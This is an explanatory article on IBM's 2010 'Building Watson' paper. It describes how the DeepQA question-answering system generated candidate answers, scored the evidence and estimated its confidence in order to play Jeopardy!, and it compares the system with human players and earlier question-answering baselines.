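# "Building Watson": the 2010 paper on IBM's DeepQA question-answering system

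## The quiz-show problem, the measure of success and the first failed attempts

Watson is a question-answering computer system that IBM built to play the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepQA is its general architecture. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) described both in the fall issue of AI Magazine, some months before Watson beat two of the show's champions on television. Ten of the twelve authors worked at IBM Research, including David Ferrucci, who led the project. The other two, Eric Nyberg and Nico Schlaefer, were at Carnegie Mellon University.

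"Building Watson" makes two main claims. The first is that after three years of work by a core team of about 20 researchers, Watson was playing "at human expert levels" in precision, confidence and speed. The second is that DeepQA is an extensible architecture, so researchers can plug in new components and adapt the system to other question-answering tasks. IBM's commercial interest lay in the second claim, because the company hoped to use the technology in fields such as health care, compliance and customer support, where the answers are found in large bodies of ordinary text.

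IBM had been looking for a successor to Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. It settled on open-domain question answering, in which a system must give an exact answer to a question on any subject, rather than a list of documents as a search engine does. Ferrucci recalled in an article for NASA's magazine ASK that executives had spent several years trying to find someone to take the project, and that most people who heard about it thought it impossible. His group finished a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and concluded that three to five years should be enough.

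### The game

The host reads three contestants a clue, which is a statement about an unnamed answer. When he finishes, a light comes on to show that they may press their buzzers, and whoever presses first gets to answer. The player gains the clue's dollar value for a correct answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one, after which the other two get a chance to answer.

A player therefore needs to judge an answer before committing to it. Suppose a clue is worth v dollars and the player's answer has a probability c of being right. The expected gain from answering is c × v − (1 − c) × v, or (2c − 1) × v, which is positive only when c is above one half. This rule can fail near the end of a game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the case of a player just short of half the leader's score, who may have to buzz on the last clue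 however low c is. Watson had to find an answer and estimate c while the host was still reading, which took one to six seconds, and about three on average. It had to do this using only stored sources, with no connection to the live web.

IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude only clues that depend on a picture or a recording and clues that the host has to explain first.

### Why the clues were hard

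One natural way to build a quiz machine is to have it identify the kind of answer each clue requires and then search a list of things of that kind. To find out how well this would work, Ferrucci and colleagues extracted the lexical answer type from each of 20,000 randomly sampled clues. The lexical answer type is the word in the clue that indicates what kind of thing the answer is. In a chess clue containing the words "this maneuver involves two pieces of the same color", the lexical answer type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling.

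They found 2,500 distinct types. The 200 most frequent covered less than half of the clues. About 12 percent of clues named no type, either because they used only a word like "it" or "this" or because they did not refer to the answer. One such clue described a kind of floral embroidery with a harsh-sounding name (crewel) without giving a noun for it. According to Ferrucci's (2010) slides, also titled *Building Watson*, no type came up in as many as 3 percent of clues. Even a perfect database of countries would therefore have helped with only a small fraction of the clues, and those clues could be about thousands of different things.

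The count exaggerates the variety a little. "Building Watson" defines a lexical answer type as a word, regardless of its meaning, so "country" and "nation" are two types, and so are "he" and "man". Merging such near-synonyms would shorten the list, but it would barely reduce the many types that occur only a handful of times. Because of these rare types, the team decided against building special-purpose databases and set out to use existing text and databases as they stood.

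Knowing the type of answer is often easier than finding the answer. In a category called "Lincoln Blogs", one clue had Abraham Lincoln complaining that Secretary Chase had just submitted something for the third time, and that he was now accepting it. The answer is "his resignation", but the word "resignation" doesn't appear in the clue. For another clue, about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, a player had to work out all four before choosing North Korea. Puzzle clues, such as those whose answers must rhyme, made up only 2 to 3 percent of clues, but they usually filled a whole category of five, and a player who missed all five could lose the game.

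Ferrucci gives an example of an early mistake. A clue in a category on New York Times headlines asked for something whose "end" in 1918 had deserved an exclamation point. The answer was World War I, but Watson gave "a sentence". Exclamation points do end sentences, but the system had given too little weight to the date. When one team member sorted the test questions by date, the team also noticed that Watson did worse on clues written after 2002, when the show began to make them funnier and less direct.

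### Precision and percent answered

Ferrucci and colleagues measured how well a system answers questions with two numbers. *Percent answered* is the share of all questions that the system chooses to answer, and *precision* is the share of those answers that are right. *Accuracy* is the precision of a system that must answer every question. Games won would be a poor measure because players can stake everything they have on a few special clues. Final scores therefore depend heavily on betting and luck, and a public contest of one or two games is too short to even this out.

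Precision and percent answered both depend on the system's confidence, its estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely its answer is to be correct. The system answers every question on which its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the percent answered and, if the confidence estimates are good, raises precision. Plotting precision against percent answered at different thresholds gives a curve whose shape shows how well the system can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

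The paper illustrates this with two imaginary systems that both have 40 percent accuracy, meaning each would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. Suppose each answers only the 50 questions on which it is most confident. If the first system has perfect confidence estimation, those 50 include all 40 that it gets right, so its precision is 80 percent. The second system has no useful confidence estimation, so it in effect picks 50 questions at random, gets about 20 right, and still has a precision of 40 percent. In a game that penalizes errors, the first system would be a decent player, while the second would steadily lose money despite having the same accuracy.

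Good confidence estimates can only partly make up for low accuracy. "Building Watson" estimates that a system competing with champions would have to answer roughly 70 percent of questions with more than 80 percent precision, which means at least 56 correct answers in every 100 questions. A system with 40 percent accuracy cannot reach that target, however well it estimates its confidence. If it answers 70 questions out of 100, at most 40 of those answers can be correct, a precision of 57 percent.

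### The human standard

To set a human benchmark, the team analyzed nearly 2,000 past games and plotted each game's winner as a dot, with the percentage of clues answered on one axis and precision on the other. "Building Watson" calls these dots the "Winners Cloud". At its center, winners answered between 40 and 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62 percent of the clues with 92 percent precision.

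These dots and a computer's curve measure different things. A human winner gets credit only for the clues on which they beat two opponents to the buzzer. The computer's curve counts every clue on which its confidence clears the threshold, as though the computer were playing alone. A contestant who is ready to answer 80 clues in 100 but loses the race to the buzzer on half of them gets a dot at 40 percent. A computer willing to answer only 40 clues would land in the same place, though it is clearly the weaker player. Ferrucci and colleagues point out this difference but still use the cloud of dots to measure Watson's progress.

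How much this matters became clearer four years later. To train Watson's betting strategy, Tesauro and colleagues, also at IBM, needed to simulate human opponents, so they had to estimate how often people try to buzz, whether or not they succeed. The game records did not show this directly, so they ran simulated games with many different attempt rates and precisions. They kept the values that best reproduced how often each possible outcome of a clue (one player right, one wrong and then another right, and so on) had occurred in more than 150,000 real clues. They then made separate estimates for the 100 players with the most wins, whom they call champions, and for the top ten, the grand champions.

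| Players | What the percentage of clues counts | Percentage of clues | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical game winners (Ferrucci and colleagues) | Buzzer races won | 40–50 | 85–95 |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 (Ferrucci and colleagues) | Buzzer races won | 62 | 92 |
| Average contestants (Tesauro and colleagues) | Attempts to buzz | 61 | 87 |
| Champions (Tesauro and colleagues) | Attempts to buzz | 80 | 89 |
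| Grand champions (Tesauro and colleagues) | Attempts to buzz | 85.5 | 91.5 |

The precision figures barely differ between the two methods, but the percentages of clues differ greatly. Even an average contestant tries to answer more clues than a typical winner gets to answer. A system that answers 70 percent of clues at 80 percent precision answers a far higher percentage than the winners in the cloud, but it falls short of the champions' estimated attempt rate and their precision. The attempt rates come from a deliberately simple model that treats all human players as equally quick on the buzzer, so the exact values deserve some caution. They are still the fairer comparison for a curve that leaves the buzzer out.

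### Four baselines

The existing technology fell far short of both standards. Most question-answering systems of the time had developed around TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its question-answering track began in 1999 with short factual questions, such as how many calories there are in a Big Mac. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* describes a task in which systems had to find answers in a fixed collection of news articles, and teams had a week to send in results. The questions were plainly worded ("When was AMWAY founded?"). Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* reports a new score that year for confidence, meaning a system's ability to recognize when it had found a correct answer. But in 2005 the main score for factual questions was accuracy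 alone, so a system lost nothing by guessing.

IBM's entry was PIQUANT (Practical Intelligent Question Answering Technology), which a team of four had been developing for six years. Ferrucci and colleagues place it among the top three to five systems at TREC, with an accuracy of around 33 percent, and present it as an example of the state of the art. The ranking is right, but the top two systems were about twice as accurate. In the 2005 results that Voorhees and Dang published, IBM's best run came third on factual questions with 32.6 percent, behind the National University of Singapore with 66.6 percent and the Language Computer Corporation with 71.3 percent. PIQUANT's failure at *Jeopardy!* is good evidence that IBM needed something new, but weaker evidence about the whole field, since the team reported no test of the two leading systems on the show's clues.

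The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT and ran it on 500 clues drawn at random from the previous 15 years of the show. It answered only 13 percent correctly. On the 5 percent of clues with the highest confidence scores, it was right 47 percent of the time. The texts it searched contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so missing source material could not have been the main problem.

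PIQUANT got about 12 right out of the 25 clues (5 percent of 500) it was most confident about. Picking 25 at random would have yielded about three correct answers, so its confidence estimates were worth something, though 25 clues is a small sample. But with 13 percent accuracy overall, even perfect confidence estimates would have given it a precision of no more than 19 percent at 70 percent answered, so the system first had to find many more correct answers.

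Around the same time, Ferrucci wanted to be sure that the challenge was not too easy. According to Baker's *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?*, an excerpt from a book on the project, he feared that a lone hacker might beat IBM to it with free software and Wikipedia. So in February 2007 he gave James Fan, a newly hired researcher and later one of the paper's authors, 500 clues and one month to build a *Jeopardy!* machine alone. Fan's "Basement Baseline" relied on Google and Wikipedia. When he typed in a jokey clue that mentioned the story "A Hunger Artist" and Max Brod, the first Wikipedia page returned was that of Franz Kafka, the correct answer. This method worked once or twice in ten tries. Fan had no time to add confidence estimates, yet by several measures his system did almost as well as PIQUANT, which had taken six years of work. Ferrucci was relieved. Baker puts PIQUANT's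 overall success at 30 percent of clues, while the paper gives 13 percent. The paper's figure is safer because it comes from the people who ran the test, and Baker's is suspiciously close to the system's TREC score.

A second established system, OpenEphyra, did no better. This open-source program, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon, had answered 45 percent of the TREC 2002 questions correctly with the help of live web search. On *Jeopardy!* clues its accuracy was below 15 percent, and its confidence estimates were too unreliable to help choose which clues to answer. The team had made little effort to adapt it and concedes that more tuning would have improved both systems.

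The remaining two baselines were simpler and more instructive for the design of DeepQA. One was a pure text search that used the words of the clue as a query, took the titles of the retrieved documents as possible answers, and treated the search engine's scores as confidence. The other searched a database for entries related to the people, places and things named in the clue. When both had to answer every clue, text search did better, because there is some text about nearly everything. But its precision hardly improved when it answered only the clues with the highest scores. Precision even dipped at the very top, because the search engine gave inflated scores to short queries, which often contain too little to single out the right document. When the database system recognized the names in a clue and found a match, it was right much more often than text search, and its confidence was a better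 guide to whether it was right, but this worked for only a limited share of the clues.

Each method had a strength that a good player needs and the other method lacked, which is a reason to try combining them. But a combination does better only if the system can determine which method to trust on each clue, and a search engine's score and a database match are not on a common scale.

The team first spent many months programming algorithms from the research literature, from deep logical analysis of sentences to methods borrowed from machine translation, and fitting them into the standard pipeline, in which a system analyzes the question, determines the answer type, searches, and selects an answer. Published results that had looked good proved hard to reproduce in a different system, and the effort made no significant difference on *Jeopardy!* clues or on the older TREC questions. Ferrucci later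 said the new working assumption was that there would be "no single algorithm, no one hero", and that the architecture would have to let many algorithms evaluate the same content from different angles and learn statistically how to weigh them. In the last quarter of 2007, the team gave up the old pipeline and adopted DeepQA.

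## How DeepQA generates candidate answers and scores the evidence

Ferrucci and colleagues list four principles behind DeepQA. *Massive parallelism* means pursuing many readings of a clue and many possible answers at once, instead of settling on one early. *Many experts* means that many separately developed programs analyze the same material. *Pervasive confidence estimation* means that each program produces scores instead of picking the answer, and a learned model combines the scores at the end. Integrating *shallow and deep knowledge* means using both quick methods that compare words and slower ones that analyze grammar or reason about dates and places. Watson used more than 100 techniques.

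"Building Watson" gives most steps only a paragraph or two. The team described them in more detail in 2012, in a special issue of the IBM Journal of Research and Development. The measurements in those papers come from the finished Watson, so they don't always match the 2010 figures.

### Collecting the texts

Watson had no web access during play, so the team had to gather everything it might need beforehand, starting with Wikipedia. In *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the answers to 3,500 clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. But when Wikipedia was the only text Watson could search, the right answer was among its candidates for 77.1 percent of clues, and Watson ranked it first for 59.0 percent. An article about the right thing often lacks the fact that the clue mentions.

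The team studied the failures and found groups of them on topics such as quotations, Bible trivia, and the plots of books and movies. It added dictionaries, books of quotations, several editions of the Bible, classic novels and newswire articles. The team kept a new source only if it gained more right answers than it lost, since irrelevant text can push a useful passage out of the search results. The team also rearranged some texts. It collected each Shakespeare character's lines into a document titled with the character's name, so that a search for a quotation would lead directly to the speaker.

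An automatic process then expanded the most popular encyclopedia articles and dictionary entries with text from the web, in four steps:

1. It searches the web for the topic of an article and downloads up to 100 pages.
2. It cuts the pages into pieces of about a paragraph.
3. A statistical model scores how relevant each piece is to the original article. The model learned this from pieces that people had marked as relevant or irrelevant for 15 Wikipedia articles.
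4. It drops repetitions and low-scoring pieces and merges the rest into a new document on the same topic.

One test question described a rare neurological disease whose symptoms include tics, swearing and grunts. The expanded document on Tourette syndrome contained sentences from several web pages that together used almost all the words of the question, and Watson found the answer through it. The process also made mistakes. It put a paragraph about the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley into the document on the novelist Aldous Huxley, and the paragraph itself wrongly called the two men brothers. (Aldous was the grandson.)

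This work expanded the text collection from 13 to 59 gigabytes. The share of clues with the right answer among the candidates rose by 10.4 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 11.4. Since accuracy rose more, the new text must have helped Watson choose between candidates as well as find them.

### Analyzing the clue

Watson first works out a clue's grammatical structure and marks the names, dates and other elements that later steps will need. It also looks for the *focus*, the part of the clue that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. In "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this form", the focus is "this form", and replacing it with "light" gives a sentence that Watson can compare with its texts. The focus often contains the lexical answer type.

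Watson then looks for relations between the things in the clue. One clue was about the two states a driver could be entering when crossing Florida's northern border. Watson can extract the relation "Florida borders x to the north" from this clue and look it up in a database.

Some clues are easier to answer in parts. One asked for an archaic term for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue (rapscallion). No single passage is likely to contain both definitions, so DeepQA runs the entire system on each half and looks for an answer that fits both. In the North Korea clue, by contrast, one question is nested inside another. The answer to the inner question, about diplomatic relations, is Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The outer question then becomes which of these four is farthest north. Few texts would discuss both questions, but a text about diplomacy can answer the inner one and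 a map database can answer the outer one.

Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues describe how they handled nested clues in *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*. One clue asked for the television series later hosted by a man whom Daniel J. Travanti had played in a 1983 movie about a kidnapping. A simple rule picks out noun phrases that begin with words like "a" or "the" and turns each into a question. Watson answered *Adam* to the question about the 1983 movie. When that title was added to the clue, Watson correctly answered *America's Most Wanted*, with a confidence of 0.96. The rule also produced a useless question about "this kidnapping", which Watson answered with "children", at a confidence of only 0.1. To decide whether to use a split, Watson multiplies its confidence in the inner answer by its confidence in the outer answer, then compares the product with its confidence in the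 answer to the undivided clue. Most bad splits score lower than the undivided clue, so they do no harm.

The rule looks only for noun phrases, so it misses some nested clues. For example, finding the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize helps identify which country he was a citizen of at the time, but the clue expresses that date as a clause ("When Einstein won...").

Splitting clues improved accuracy only slightly. On 1,269 clues from Final Jeopardy!, the harder clue that ends each game, it corrected 23 wrong answers but made 5 right ones wrong, a gain of 1.4 percentage points on an accuracy of about 51 percent. One reason is that a single fact is often enough to answer a clue that contains several. Even without splitting, Watson did better than average on clues that contained independent facts.

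### Finding candidates

Watson next uses the analyzed clue to produce possible answers. It turns the clue into one or more search queries, as Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues explain in *Finding needles in the haystack*. For "Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in this depression-era grifter flick", the first query gives the two actors' names twice the weight of ordinary words. A second, shorter query contains only the description of the film, since a description is sometimes enough to identify the answer.

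Watson runs several kinds of search because the answer can be in different places. The Wikipedia article on Merle Haggard matches nearly everything in a clue about a country singer who went to prison for robbery and received a pardon from Ronald Reagan, so its title becomes a candidate. When a clue asks which country Aleksander Kwasniewski became president of, the best place to look is his article, whose first sentence mentions Poland. For other clues, two search engines look for short passages anywhere in the collection, and Watson takes candidates from those passages, mostly phrases that have their own Wikipedia articles. For a few types of answer, such as US presidents, it can use a complete list.

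Databases contributed little. In 2010, Watson could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2 percent of clues, and in the finished system lookup produced the right candidate for 3.53 percent. Chu-Carroll and colleagues explain the low figure in their paper on search. The 20 most common relations appear in about 11 percent of clues. Watson detects about 60 percent of these, matches the name in the clue to the right database entry about 80 percent of the time, and has a database with the needed relation in about 80 percent of cases. Multiplying these four rates gives about 4 percent. Each additional relation would have helped less than the one before, because the rarer relations each occur in only a handful of clues.

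Together, the searches produce several hundred candidates. At this stage the team cared much more about including the right answer than excluding wrong ones. Its working target was to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for 85 percent of questions.

That 85% is an upper limit on accuracy, because the later steps cannot add an answer that the search missed. Even with perfect judgment of the evidence, Watson would get 15 questions in 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. The limit matters less in a game where players can choose not to answer. A system that answers 70 questions out of 100 could in principle pick all 70 from the 85 it can get right.

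Chu-Carroll and colleagues later tested Watson on 3,344 new clues, excluding puzzles and other special types. The right answer was among the candidates for 87.17 percent of the clues, and Watson ranked it first for 71.32 percent. By then, Watson missed slightly more clues because it ranked a wrong answer first (about 16 in 100) than because the right answer was not among its candidates (about 13 in 100).

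In about three-quarters of the cases where the right answer was missing, the search had failed, usually because of irrelevant detail in the clue. One clue mentioned the chef Mario Batali but asked which animal's neck lardo comes from. The answer was a pig, but the search returned many pages about Batali. In the remaining quarter, Watson found a suitable passage but failed to extract the answer, typically because it was a common noun or a verb instead of a name.

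The same tests give good evidence for using several searches. When the team used only a conventional passage search but kept all of Watson's scorers, accuracy fell from 71.32 to 54.9 percent. Most of the search methods overlapped heavily, but removing any one of them lost some right answers that no other method found.

Several hundred candidates are too many to examine closely in a few seconds. Watson therefore runs quick checks first, such as whether a candidate is likely to be of the right type, and combines the results into one score. About 100 candidates pass this *soft filter* and go on to slower tests that use additional evidence. The filter is soft because the rest still go directly to the final ranking. However, a right answer that fails the filter is much less likely to be ranked first, because it lacks the additional evidence.

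### Scoring the evidence

For each candidate that passes the filter, Watson searches its texts again, this time requiring the candidate to appear in the passage. *Textual evidence gathering and analysis* (2012) describes these searches, which run in parallel. Adding the right answer to the query can bring up a supporting passage that may have ranked too low in the original search to be retrieved.

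More than 50 scorers then rate the candidates and the evidence. "Building Watson" uses the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon, to show how the scorers differ. One of the retrieved passages reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

One scorer counts the words that the clue and the passage share. It gives more weight to rare words because, as Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, a word that appears in many documents is weak evidence of whether any one of them is relevant. Here the clue and the passage share "pardoned" and the date, which is good evidence that the passage is about the right event. But the passage contains both Nixon and Ford, so the two candidates get almost the same score.

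Another scorer looks for the longest similar sequences of words. It matches the date, "on Sept. 8, 1974", which again doesn't distinguish between the two men.

A third scorer compares grammatical roles. It represents each sentence as a graph in which words are points and the grammatical or semantic relations between them are lines. In the clue, "he" receives the pardon. In the passage, Nixon receives it and Ford grants it, so Nixon gets a good score and Ford a lower one. The comparison still works even though the clue is in the passive voice and the passage in the active. McCord, Murdock and Boguraev explain in *Deep parsing in Watson* that their parser gives "John sold a fish" and "A fish was sold by John" the same structure.

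This kind of comparison needs a full sentence that contains both the candidate and the terms of the clue. Dictionary definitions usually lack the word they define, so the team automatically rewrote them, turning "a set of structured activities" into "A program is a set of structured activities." The comparison also works better when the collection states the same fact in several ways, which was another reason to add text from the web. Watson also needs word matching, which is cruder but still gives some evidence when the parser fails or the wording is too different.

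Other scorers use facts about the candidate itself. One clue asked who began collecting taxes in Andalusia in 1594, and Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Cervantes, the right answer, lived from 1547 to 1616. Anyone else alive in 1594 would also pass this check, so the evidence that Cervantes collected taxes has to come from other scorers. A similar check on location favors Beijing over Sydney when a clue asks for an Asian city.

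Checking the type of an answer was harder because the clues contained thousands of types, and mistakes here often led to wrong answers. The team used several type-checking programs, each of which matched the type word in the clue to its own list of types. Some of the knowledge came from ordinary sentences. For example, a program can extract that Aachen is a city from a statement that it was the first major German city the Allies occupied. Counting many such statements shows that writers often call Aachen a city or a town and seldom call it a junction. Murdock and Tesauro report that Watson was less precise without its type scorers, whatever percentage of questions it answered. The loss in precision was greater when Watson answered 70 percent of questions than when it answered all of them, so the scorers also improved its confidence estimates.

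The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* roughly calculates that 100 candidate answers, with 100 pieces of evidence each and up to 100 scores for each piece, would produce about a million scores for one question. Ferrucci and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of potentially hundreds of thousands.

### From two hours to a few seconds

Early versions of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. By 2010 the team had spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between 3 and 5 seconds. Two hours divided by 2,500 is about 2.9 seconds, so the result was close to what a perfectly even split of the work would achieve.

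The work can be divided this way because most of it consists of small tasks that don't depend on each other. Watson can look for evidence about Nixon, for example, without using its results for Ford. *Making Watson fast*, by Epstein, Schor and colleagues, describes how the team extended this division to single passages. Earlier question-answering systems typically passed a whole set of passages to one program for ranking. In DeepQA, a scorer can examine one passage at a time, so different processors can score different passages simultaneously. One processor could easily need 100 seconds to search the whole text collection, so the team also divided the collection into 79 parts and searched them all at once.

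Some of the work can't run in parallel. Watson has to analyze the clue before it can search, and find candidates before it can look for evidence about them. Moving data between machines also takes time. In an early test with dummy programs that did no real analysis, this took more than 3 seconds, until the team cut it to less than 1.

The team therefore also had to reduce the work Watson did during the game. It parsed the text collection in advance, which took days on hundreds of processors, and kept all the data in memory to avoid reading from slow disks. For very short clues, Watson computed a quick answer without the additional evidence, so that it had one ready when it was time to buzz in. Because of these measures, the division above is only a rough estimate of how much parallel computing contributed.

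In 2010 Watson answered more than 85 percent of questions in 5 seconds or less. That was still slow for Jeopardy!, where the host reads an average clue in about 3 seconds. The finished system averaged less than 3 seconds per question on 2,300 cores.

The same programs working on the same texts would have chosen the same answers on one processor, but two hours later. Epstein and colleagues write that the project spent two years on accuracy and confidence before starting work on speed. More processors helped with accuracy indirectly, because they let the team use slow methods, such as a separate search for every candidate, and test far more ideas. The team ran over 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor hours each, which would have taken more than 1,200 years on a single processor.

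## How DeepQA turns many scores into one confidence

When the scorers have finished, Watson has several hundred candidates and a long list of scores for each. Some scores are probabilities and others are counts, and many are missing because the scorer had no data to evaluate. Watson has to reduce all this to one answer and one estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

DeepQA learns how to combine its scores from old clues with known answers. Nobody could write a good rule for this by hand, and any such rule would need rewriting whenever someone added a scorer. "Building Watson" outlines a two-level method. The system groups the scores by kind, such as type checks or passage scores, and trains an intermediate model on each group. Another model, the *metalearner*, then learns how to combine their outputs. The team took this idea from two older techniques. In *stacked generalization*,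 the outputs of some models become the inputs of another. In a *mixture of experts*, different models specialize in different kinds of input.

*A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) describes the finished system, which learned from about 25,000 clues. These produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, or roughly 228 candidates per clue. Each pair had 550 features, while the earliest version of Watson had combined only two.

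### Merging equivalent answers

A search can return the same answer under several names, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". DeepQA merges these equivalent answers and combines their scores before it computes a confidence, because otherwise each name would have only part of the evidence. For example, if a clue asks for a president from Massachusetts, one source may show that John F. Kennedy was a president, and another that Jack Kennedy came from Massachusetts. Merging the two names produces a single candidate with support for both facts.

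Watson finds equivalent answers using rules about word forms and personal names, along with tables of alternative names from Wikipedia. These methods make mistakes, and Gondek and colleagues give the example of merging "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport". If Watson then answered with the airport, it would get the clue wrong despite having found the right answer. The finished system therefore ranks the candidates once before merging them and normally keeps the higher-ranked name.

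Watson also merges an answer with a more specific version of it. In one practice game, a clue described something the Lady of the Lake gave, which went back into the lake when King Arthur died. Watson had merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". When the host asked for a more specific answer, Watson had "Excalibur" ready.

### Weighing the scores

Watson computes confidence by *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

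confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

The x's are the features, b₁ onward are their weights, and b₀ is the intercept. Training finds the weights that best separate right candidates from wrong ones in the old clues.

Take the clue about Nixon's pardon, with invented numbers. Suppose there are only three features. Word overlap and sequence match each have a weight of 1, grammatical role has a weight of 3, and the intercept is −3. Nixon scores 0.9 on all three features, so z = −3 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 2.7 = 1.5, which gives a confidence of about 0.82. Ford also scores 0.9 on the first two but only 0.1 on grammatical role, so z = −3 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.9, which gives a confidence of about 0.29. Nixon finishes well ahead because the one feature on which their scores differ has a large weight.

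The two confidences add up to more than 1, even though only one of the men can be the answer. This can happen because the formula treats each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question.

The main stages of the ranking had about 94 wrong candidates for each right one, so a model that rejected every candidate would judge about 99 percent of them correctly but never answer a clue. The team tried several remedies and settled on giving each wrong candidate half the weight of a right one during training.

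### Preparing the features

A candidate can appear in many passages, each with its own score, but the formula takes only one number per feature, so the team chose a merging rule for each feature. Taking the best score works well for the strict grammatical scorers, because one passage that clearly states the fact is enough. For word matching, support from several passages is stronger evidence than support from one, but simply adding the scores can let many weak passages outweigh a few good ones.

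For many passage scores, the team found that a *decaying sum* worked best. Watson sorts the scores in descending order and adds the best score, half of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. Passages scoring 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.05, while five passages scoring 0.3 give about 0.58. A plain sum would rank the five weak passages higher, with 1.5 against 1.4. A decaying sum stays below twice the best score, however many passages there are.

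All these rules lose some information because they reduce each passage to one score before combining it with the others. Agarwal, Murdock and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-dimensional feature merger for Question Answering*, illustrate this with a clue about a large land animal with large ears. One passage describes the African elephant as a very large land animal, and another mentions its large ears. For the hippo, one passage confirms that it is a large land animal, but the other mentions its small ears. If Watson keeps only the best passage for each animal, both animals seem to match about half of the clue. The team instead recorded how well each passage matched each word of the clue, then combined the results word by word. In a simplified Watson whose only passage scorer was the grammatical one, this raised accuracy on 3,505 clues from 52.2 to 57.3 percent.

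How much a score means can also depend on the other candidates. When a clue asks for a country, being a country is stronger evidence for a candidate if few of the others are countries. Watson therefore adds a *standardized* copy of each feature, which it computes by subtracting the average for all candidates on that clue and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and countries score 1 while everything else scores 0. A country's standardized score is 1 if 50 of the candidates are countries, and about 10 if it is the only one.

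This adds some comparison between candidates to a formula that otherwise scores each one separately. Ravichandran, Hovy and Och (2003) had already found, in *Statistical QA*, that a question-answering system did clearly better when trained to rank candidates against each other than when trained to classify them one at a time.

A scorer that compares dates can't produce a score if the clue contains no date. Entering only a zero would make this look like a bad match, so Watson adds a flag that equals 1 when the score is missing. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the score itself is then set to 0. The flag is a separate feature with its own weight, so in effect the model learns from the training clues how much a missing score should count for or against a candidate.

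### The seven phases

Watson applies logistic regression several times, in a sequence of seven phases:

1. *Hitlist normalization* ranks all the candidates and keeps the best 100.
2. *Base* ranks those 100 again, using different weights for different types of clue.
3. *Transfer learning* adjusts the results for rarer types of clue.
4. *Answer merging* combines equivalent answers and ranks the candidates again.
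5. *Elite* reranks the top five, using a model that has learned only from leading candidates.
6. *Evidence diffusion* passes evidence from one candidate to a related one.
7. *Multi-answers* joins candidates when a clue asks for more than one thing.

Later phases can use the rank and confidence from earlier ones as features, which is the idea behind stacked generalization. Removing implausible candidates early also makes the standardized scores more useful, because each remaining candidate is then compared with plausible ones. A feature may help to separate the last five candidates even if it hardly matters among hundreds.

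DeepQA used separate models, each with its own weights, for puzzles, multiple-choice questions, dates and numbers, and clues with no focus or no lexical answer type. Separate weights are useful because, for example, checking an answer's type doesn't help when the clue names no type. This approach resembles a mixture of experts, except that people chose the categories of clue.

Rare clue types have few training examples, and a model with hundreds of features can easily learn accidental patterns from them. For these types, the team aimed for about one feature for every ten training clues. Final Jeopardy! clues get their own model only in the transfer learning phase. This model starts from the confidence the base model learned from ordinary clues and learns how far to adjust it.

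Evidence diffusion handles cases where most of the evidence points to a wrong answer that is closely related to the right one. For one clue, Watson had to name the country that a traveler could reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts connect the airport with Pyongyang rather than North Korea, so Pyongyang could rank first even though it is not a country. Because North Korea is the right type of answer and Pyongyang is located there, Watson copies Pyongyang's scores to North Korea as additional features. The model learns how much weight to give these copied scores. Watson relies on a list of relations that the team selected in advance and does not check whether a relation makes sense for the particular clue.

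### How much the method helped

The team also tried support vector machines, boosting, decision trees and neural networks, which are all common machine-learning methods. Gondek and colleagues write that regularized logistic regression consistently did better, though they give no figures for the comparison. *Regularized* means that training penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training clues. The method also suited the team's work. They used the ranking software in more than 7,000 experiments and had to retrain it whenever a scorer changed, so a method that needed careful tuning each time would have been a burden.

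Logistic regression may not have been the best choice. *Learning to rank for robust question answering* (Agarwal, Raghavan and colleagues, 2012), which two members of the Watson team co-wrote, compared five ranking methods and then combined their rankings. One combination always beat the ranking method Watson had used on television. That result concerns the order of the answers, but Watson also needed a usable confidence for its top answer.

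Gondek and colleagues measured their own improvements against a single phase of logistic regression:

| Change | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standardized features | about 0.5 |
| Better handling of missing scores | 2.4 |
| All seven phases, including separate models for clue types | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.5 |

The 0.5 is the total gain minus the other two gains, and unlike them it was not statistically significant. Handling missing scores well helped more than all the additional phases combined, which makes sense because many scorers apply to only some of the clues.

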